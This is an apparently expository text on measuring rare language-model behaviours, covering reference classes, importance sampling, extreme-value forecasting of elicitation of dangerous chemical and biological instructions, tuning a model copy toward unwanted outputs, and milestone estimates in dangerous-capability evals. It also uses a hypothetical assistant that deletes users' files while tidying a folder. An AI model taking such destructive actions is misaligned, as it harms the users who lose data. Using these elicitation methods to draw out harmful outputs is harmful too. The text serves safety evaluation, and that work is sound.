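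A related difficulty is the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of 50-year-olds, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and each class has a different death rate. It isn't clear which rate is this person's probability of dying within ten years. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty affects all the leading interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency.

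Once the prompt and the sampling settings are fixed, every set of a language model's outputs has a definite probability, which removes part of the problem. But the problem returns when someone asks what the model can do in general. The geometry problem is a competition-style problem, a problem about circles and an exercise in inversion, and a base model might solve 30% of problems about circles but almost none that call for inversion. Hájek suggests treating probabilities as conditional on a reference class from the start. A behavior would then be latent relative to a given class of outputs and a given set of prompts, and the three researchers' findings would be compatible, since each is about a different class. But a developer deciding whether to pay for an RL run would still need to know which class matters.

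### Rules for choosing a class

No formula picks the class, but researchers can make it harder to fit one to a verdict. The easiest way is to use the class that the task defines, such as programs that pass the unit tests, because the person who wrote the tests usually had no stake in whether RL elicits skills or creates them. Lucky guesses can still count, and a strict format can exclude correct answers, as it did for the base model on ProRL's puzzles. A task can also define more than one class. The answer to the teacher's geometry problem is a number, but the teacher wrote it to give students practice with inversion, so the class could be all solutions that reach the right number or only those that use inversion. For claims about habits, such as checking one's work, there is no task to define the class.

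Researchers can also choose the class before they sample from the base model. If they choose it because it appears in the samples, it will look more common than it is. Suppose a researcher could describe the trained model's approach in 200 ways, each defining a class that contains one base-model output in 10,000. In a run of 1,000 samples, each class has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once, so about 19 of the 200 will appear. If the researcher picks one of those 19, its estimated probability will be at least 0.1%, ten times the true figure. Estimating the probability from new samples drawn after choosing the class removes this bias.

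Fixing 200 classes beforehand and reporting only the one that gives the desired verdict has a similar effect to drawing a class to fit it. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, argues that understanding this problem, known as multiple testing, requires going back to Cournot's principle. The description-length bound suggests correcting for it by counting the bits needed to pick one of the 200 classes, which is log2(200), or about 7.6. The chosen class then has to be 200 times less probable to be as surprising as a class that was the only one fixed beforehand. Readers can apply this correction only if they know about the other 199 classes.

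Choosing a class before drawing any samples makes its probability meaningful, but it doesn't ensure that the class describes a behavior. A researcher could choose the trained model's exact solution as the class in advance, then correctly report that the base model never wrote it. But the base model would almost never repeat one of its own answers word for word either, so the class is useless for showing whether the behavior is latent.

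Reporting probabilities for a nested series of classes makes the verdict depend less on the choice of any one class. For the geometry problem, the series would narrow from right answers to valid derivations to solutions by inversion. A class is at least as probable as any class inside it, so if the base model practically never produces the widest class that anyone would accept, it practically never produces the narrower ones either. If the narrowest reasonable class is common, all the wider ones are too. The geometry problem falls between these cases, so readers still have to decide which class they care about. The researcher also chooses where the series starts and ends, and some relevant classes don't fit into it. For example, "attempts by inversion, successful or not" doesn't fit because it includes wrong answers but leaves out right answers reached by other methods.

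Researchers can also check whether the verdict holds after small changes to the class or the prompt, such as rewording the question, using another judge, or accepting a derivation with one arithmetic slip. Suppose accepting slips raises the number of valid derivations in the 1,000 samples from 6 to 9, and a stricter judge lowers it to 4. The estimate then ranges from 0.4% to 0.9%, so the conclusion that the base model rarely finds a valid derivation still holds. By contrast, changing the judge reversed the trend in Kou and colleagues' count of revisions, so a verdict based on either model judge alone would have been fragile.

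A verdict can stay the same under all these changes and still be wrong, because the variants may share a flaw. For example, ten versions of a check that looks only at the final answer will all accept a lucky guess. A small change that reverses the verdict is not always a bad sign either. A proof that leaves out one case may differ from a complete proof by a single sentence, and a class of valid proofs should include only the complete one.

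## Classes too rare to appear in samples

None of the 1,000 invented samples for the geometry problem used inversion, so the table listed that class's probability as unknown. But 1,000 misses do limit how large it can be. If a class has probability s, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − s)^n. To find the largest s that fits an empty sample at 95% confidence, a researcher solves

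(1 − s)^n = 0.05.

For small s, this gives an upper bound of about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 draws. *The Invisible Leash?* uses this rule to set its 0.04% cutoff for 8,192 draws.

A sample with no successes gives no positive lower bound on the success probability s. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when s is far below 1/n, where n is the number of draws, the observed success rate is almost always 0, so it can't distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. If s = 10^-10, 8,192 draws will contain no successes 99.9999% of the time, and if s = 10^-20, the percentage is only slightly higher. Bringing the upper bound down to 10^-10 would take 30 billion draws without a success. Any method that needs fewer draws has to use information besides the count of successes, and each such method adds assumptions.

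### Importance sampling

One way to study a rare class is to sample from a different distribution q, in which the class is common, and then correct for the change. The correction multiplies each success by the ratio of its probability under the base model p to its probability under q:

s = average over samples from q of [p(y) / q(y)] × 1(y in class),

where 1(y in class) is 1 if the text y belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling.

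Suppose the base model opens a solution to the geometry problem with inversion once in a million samples, and half of the solutions that open this way succeed. A researcher changes the sampler so that this opening comes up half the time. A quarter of the new samples then succeed by inversion, and each is weighted by the ratio of the opening's old probability to its new one, 10^-6 / 0.5 = 2 × 10^-6. The estimated probability that the base model succeeds by inversion is 0.25 × 2 × 10^-6 = 5 × 10^-7. A hundred samples are enough for a rough figure, whereas plain sampling would take about two million draws per success.

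The method can fail without warning. Suppose the base model also sometimes starts with coordinates, gives up, switches to inversion and succeeds, and that this happens in 5 of every million samples. The changed sampler takes this route only about once in 400,000 samples, so nearly every run of 100 will miss it and give an estimate of 5 × 10^-7, when the true probability is 5.5 × 10^-6. The estimates are correct on average over a huge number of runs, but almost every one is too low by a factor of 11.

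Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on classes made up of a single token. The model always picks its highest-scoring token, so the randomness comes from the prompt, and they estimated how often a random prompt makes a particular token score highest. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

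Two of their methods use importance sampling and shift the prompts toward tokens that raise the target's score. Another, which they call activation extrapolation, records the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts, without searching for one that produces the target. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns n records into n² synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic records for which the target token would have the highest score.

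Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but activation extrapolation also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples, which is sometimes impossible. For instance, nobody can feasibly find an input that the hash function SHA-256 turns into a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 2^-256. Extrapolation depends on the independence assumption, which ordinary samples can't check in the rare region. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this work with a method that samples adaptively in the space of internal activity, because text is discrete and hard to change in small steps.

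These experiments are a starting point. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single unwanted token, and that the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs.

### Forecasting from the most responsive prompts

A behavior that never appears after one prompt may appear after another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developer tested. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows the behavior, which is the class probability s for that prompt.

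Jones and colleagues then study how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They give each query a score, −ln(−ln s), where s is its elicitation probability. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in the upper tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

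For example, suppose that the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1% of at least 10^-4. Ten times as many queries reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, a division by 1.5. On a straight line, each further factor of ten divides it by 1.5 again:

| Number of queries | Largest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-6 | Test |
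| 1,000 | 10^-4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^-2.7, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^-1.8, or 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this method on models from Anthropic, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

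Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because computing it takes a single pass through the network. Jones and colleagues note that this misses other wordings of the same instructions, so they ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any answer containing a telling keyword. They had to estimate each elicitation probability by drawing 100 or 500 outputs. The average forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5.

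The class version of the method fails when no sampled output contains the keyword after any query, because every estimated probability is then zero and there is no trend to extrapolate. A researcher could reword the geometry problem a thousand ways, but would still need a few wordings that sometimes lead to inversion. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and people who adapt their attacks to the model will violate that assumption. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for query counts up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the test set.

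### Rare-event sampling for whole texts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics to estimate the probability of rare classes of whole texts after a fixed prompt, which is closer to the question about latency. The paper estimates how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes something hard to read. The classes are ranges of a readability index, which rises with the number of characters per word and words per sentence.

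The procedure starts with one completion, cuts it at some point and lets the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors higher scores. After many edits, each text appears with a frequency proportional to its probability under the model times a known factor that grows with the score. Dorman and colleagues repeat this with increasingly strong factors, then remove the factors mathematically and combine the results. With about as many generated tokens as direct sampling, some 400 million, the procedure estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could measure. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest classes changed by nearly 100%, so they consider these estimates likely to be right only to an order of magnitude.

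A high score on the readability index is supposed to indicate prose for older readers, but many of the highest-scoring completions repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the index counts as a very long word. An estimate of the class probability can be accurate even though the class contains little of the behavior the researcher had in mind.

A readability score also lets the procedure move toward the class gradually. But "solves the problem by inversion" is either true or false, so a failed attempt scores zero even if it nearly succeeded. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoother substitute score that rises as a text gets closer to the class.

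*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) allows the class to be any yes-or-no property of a whole output and trains on a separate stand-in score. It uses importance sampling, with a slightly altered copy of the model as the sampling distribution q. Training changes the copy's parameters to raise the stand-in score, with a penalty for differing from the original model. If the class is "the agent gains elevated permissions and deletes data", the stand-in might reward any text that contains the delete command. The stand-in can also reward texts outside the class, because the researcher checks for the real property at the end. But it should not leave out important parts of the class, since the altered model may then almost never write those texts.

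Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10^-9, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. They knew the true probabilities from independent calculations. For events below 10^-7 on GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs, on average. For the simplest events, which depend on whether a certain token appears, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. They report that Dorman and colleagues' procedure found no examples of events rarer than about 10^-5, probably because small edits rarely turn one kind of text into a very different one.

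The ideal q is the base model's distribution restricted to the class, so each member becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/s. Ideal reward training aims at this same distribution, but RL often makes a model's solutions less varied, so an RL-trained model can be a poor choice of q. Suppose a researcher tries to estimate the base model's s without ever seeing it succeed, by sampling the trained model's correct solutions and weighting each by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model. In the earlier example with a divergence of 100 nats, a typical weight would be about 10^-43. Even if the base model solves the problem in 2% of attempts, the estimate from any feasible number of samples would probably be many orders of magnitude too low. Like single-text probabilities, the weights would measure how improbable the trained model's particular solutions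 are under the base model.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the altered distribution. The program draws every token from the original model but takes more samples from partial texts that look promising. In weighted ensemble methods generally, a program that copies a partial text divides its weight among the copies, so the total weight does not change. The program still needs some way to recognize a promising beginning, and it will take few samples along a route that looks unpromising until its last step.

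### Multiplying the probabilities of steps

For tasks that take an agent many actions, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed estimating the chance of success from partial progress. In their milestone method, a researcher divides the task into steps, starts the agent at the beginning of each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

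P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 done) × … × P(step k | steps 1 to k − 1 done).

If a task has four steps and each succeeds 10% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 10^-4. A hundred runs from the start of each step would give about ten successes per step, enough for a usable estimate. With 400 runs of the whole task, there would be a 96% chance that every run failed.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could solve often enough to measure the success rate directly. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the estimates matched the measured rates for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, as a user would, the method underestimated the success rate, and for seven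 tasks the true rate was outside its 97.5% confidence interval. They had chosen tasks whose steps depend on one another, which should have helped the method.

The product of the milestone probabilities underestimates the chance of solving the problem because it counts only one path. Suppose the milestones for the geometry problem are the stages of a solution by inversion: choose a center, turn the circles into lines, solve the easier problem and translate the answer back. The product might correctly come to 5.5 × 10^-6. But 0.6% of attempts in the invented sample gave valid derivations by coordinates, so the product would be about a thousand times too low as an estimate of solving the problem. It could be right as an estimate for the narrower class of solutions by inversion, because all of them go through those stages.

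In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong gives an even narrower measure for when the other methods fail, which is the probability that the agent assigns to a written demonstration of the task. This is a valid lower bound on the agent's chance of success, but it can be a hundred orders of magnitude too low because the demonstration is a single text.

In Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, the model writes N possible continuations at each step, the program sorts them from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first one that makes progress. A choice at position i multiplies the estimated probability by 1 / [i(i + 1)]. These factors (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ...) add up to 1 over all positions, so they work like the description lengths discussed earlier, and a choice further down the list takes more bits. But the factors don't measure how often the model makes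 progress by itself. If nearly every continuation is good, the expert takes the first one and the factor is still 1/2. Ten such steps give an estimate of 1 in 1,024 for a task the model would almost always complete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, these estimates showed little relation to the true success rates and were consistently too low.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what a developer can conclude if an agent fails every run at every milestone. They reanalyze a case from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a bound of only 9% at the same confidence. Both bounds are based on forty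 failures, so the first is tighter only because it assumes that the agent has to pass all four milestones and that its chances of passing each one multiply.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* explicitly assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone, that no other route to the goal exists, and that, whatever happened in earlier attempts, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the rate measured in the test. The test can't check the last assumption. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both in the 5% of runs where some hidden circumstance holds and neither in the rest. Each milestone has a measured pass rate of 5%, and multiplying the rates gives 0.25%, but the agent completes the task in 5% of runs.

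Even if all the assumptions hold, the conclusion depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can use the forty failures above to guarantee that its chance of completing the task within 169 tries at individual milestones is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same guarantee covers only 10 tries.

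### Too rare to test, common enough to happen

If a reliable estimate puts a class's probability at 10^-7, the behavior is absent for many purposes. A training run that draws 230 samples for a problem has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of producing it at least once, so RL will almost certainly have nothing to reinforce, and a person who asks once will almost certainly not see it either. By Li and Liu's standard of accessible support, the behavior is inaccessible in both cases.

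A deployed model answers far more queries than anyone tests. Yang and colleagues note that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Suppose an assistant asked to tidy a folder deletes all the files with a probability of 10^-7. The developer tests it 8,192 times and sees no deletion, which happens in 99.9% of such tests. If users make 20 million such requests a day, the assistant will empty two folders a day on average, or about 730 a year. The test gave an upper bound of 0.037% on the deletion rate, which would allow up to 7,300 deletions a day, so it could not have shown whether the assistant was safe.

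Users make 7.3 billion requests a year, so to expect less than one deletion a year, s must be below 1 in 7.3 billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 22 billion test runs without a deletion. In general, showing by plain sampling that less than one failure is expected takes three times as many tests as there will be uses, which is why a developer might accept the assumptions behind the other methods.

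The figure of 10^-7 is an average over requests, and two different situations could produce it. Every request might carry the same tiny risk, or one request in a million might contain an odd folder name that makes the assistant delete the files 10% of the time. Both give two deletions a day, and 8,192 tests on ordinary requests would miss both. But in the second situation, anyone who finds the name can reproduce the failure within a few tries, much as a password brings out an ability that training has hidden. Because the behavior is common after the right request, it makes more sense to call it latent there than in the first situation. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can also be high when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

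Some behaviors would not count as latent even if we included every answer a model gives in deployment, because the number of answers is limited. Dorman and colleagues cite Google's report that Gemini processes around 10^15 tokens a month. If these were all 500-token answers, there would be about 2 × 10^12 answers a month. A class of answers with a probability of 10^-15 would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in a year, even if every user asked the right question. The unpublished 20-digit number from earlier, with a probability of 10^-20, would almost certainly not appear.

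Scale also matters less for useful abilities than for harmful ones. Deleting a folder does damage whether or not anyone is looking for that behavior, but a correct proof that appears once in ten million answers helps only someone who can recognize it. The other 9,999,999 users get a wrong proof. If a verifier can check the proofs, a laboratory could draw ten million samples, keep the correct one and train on it. Training could therefore use a class with a probability of 10^-7, though each success would take about five billion tokens.
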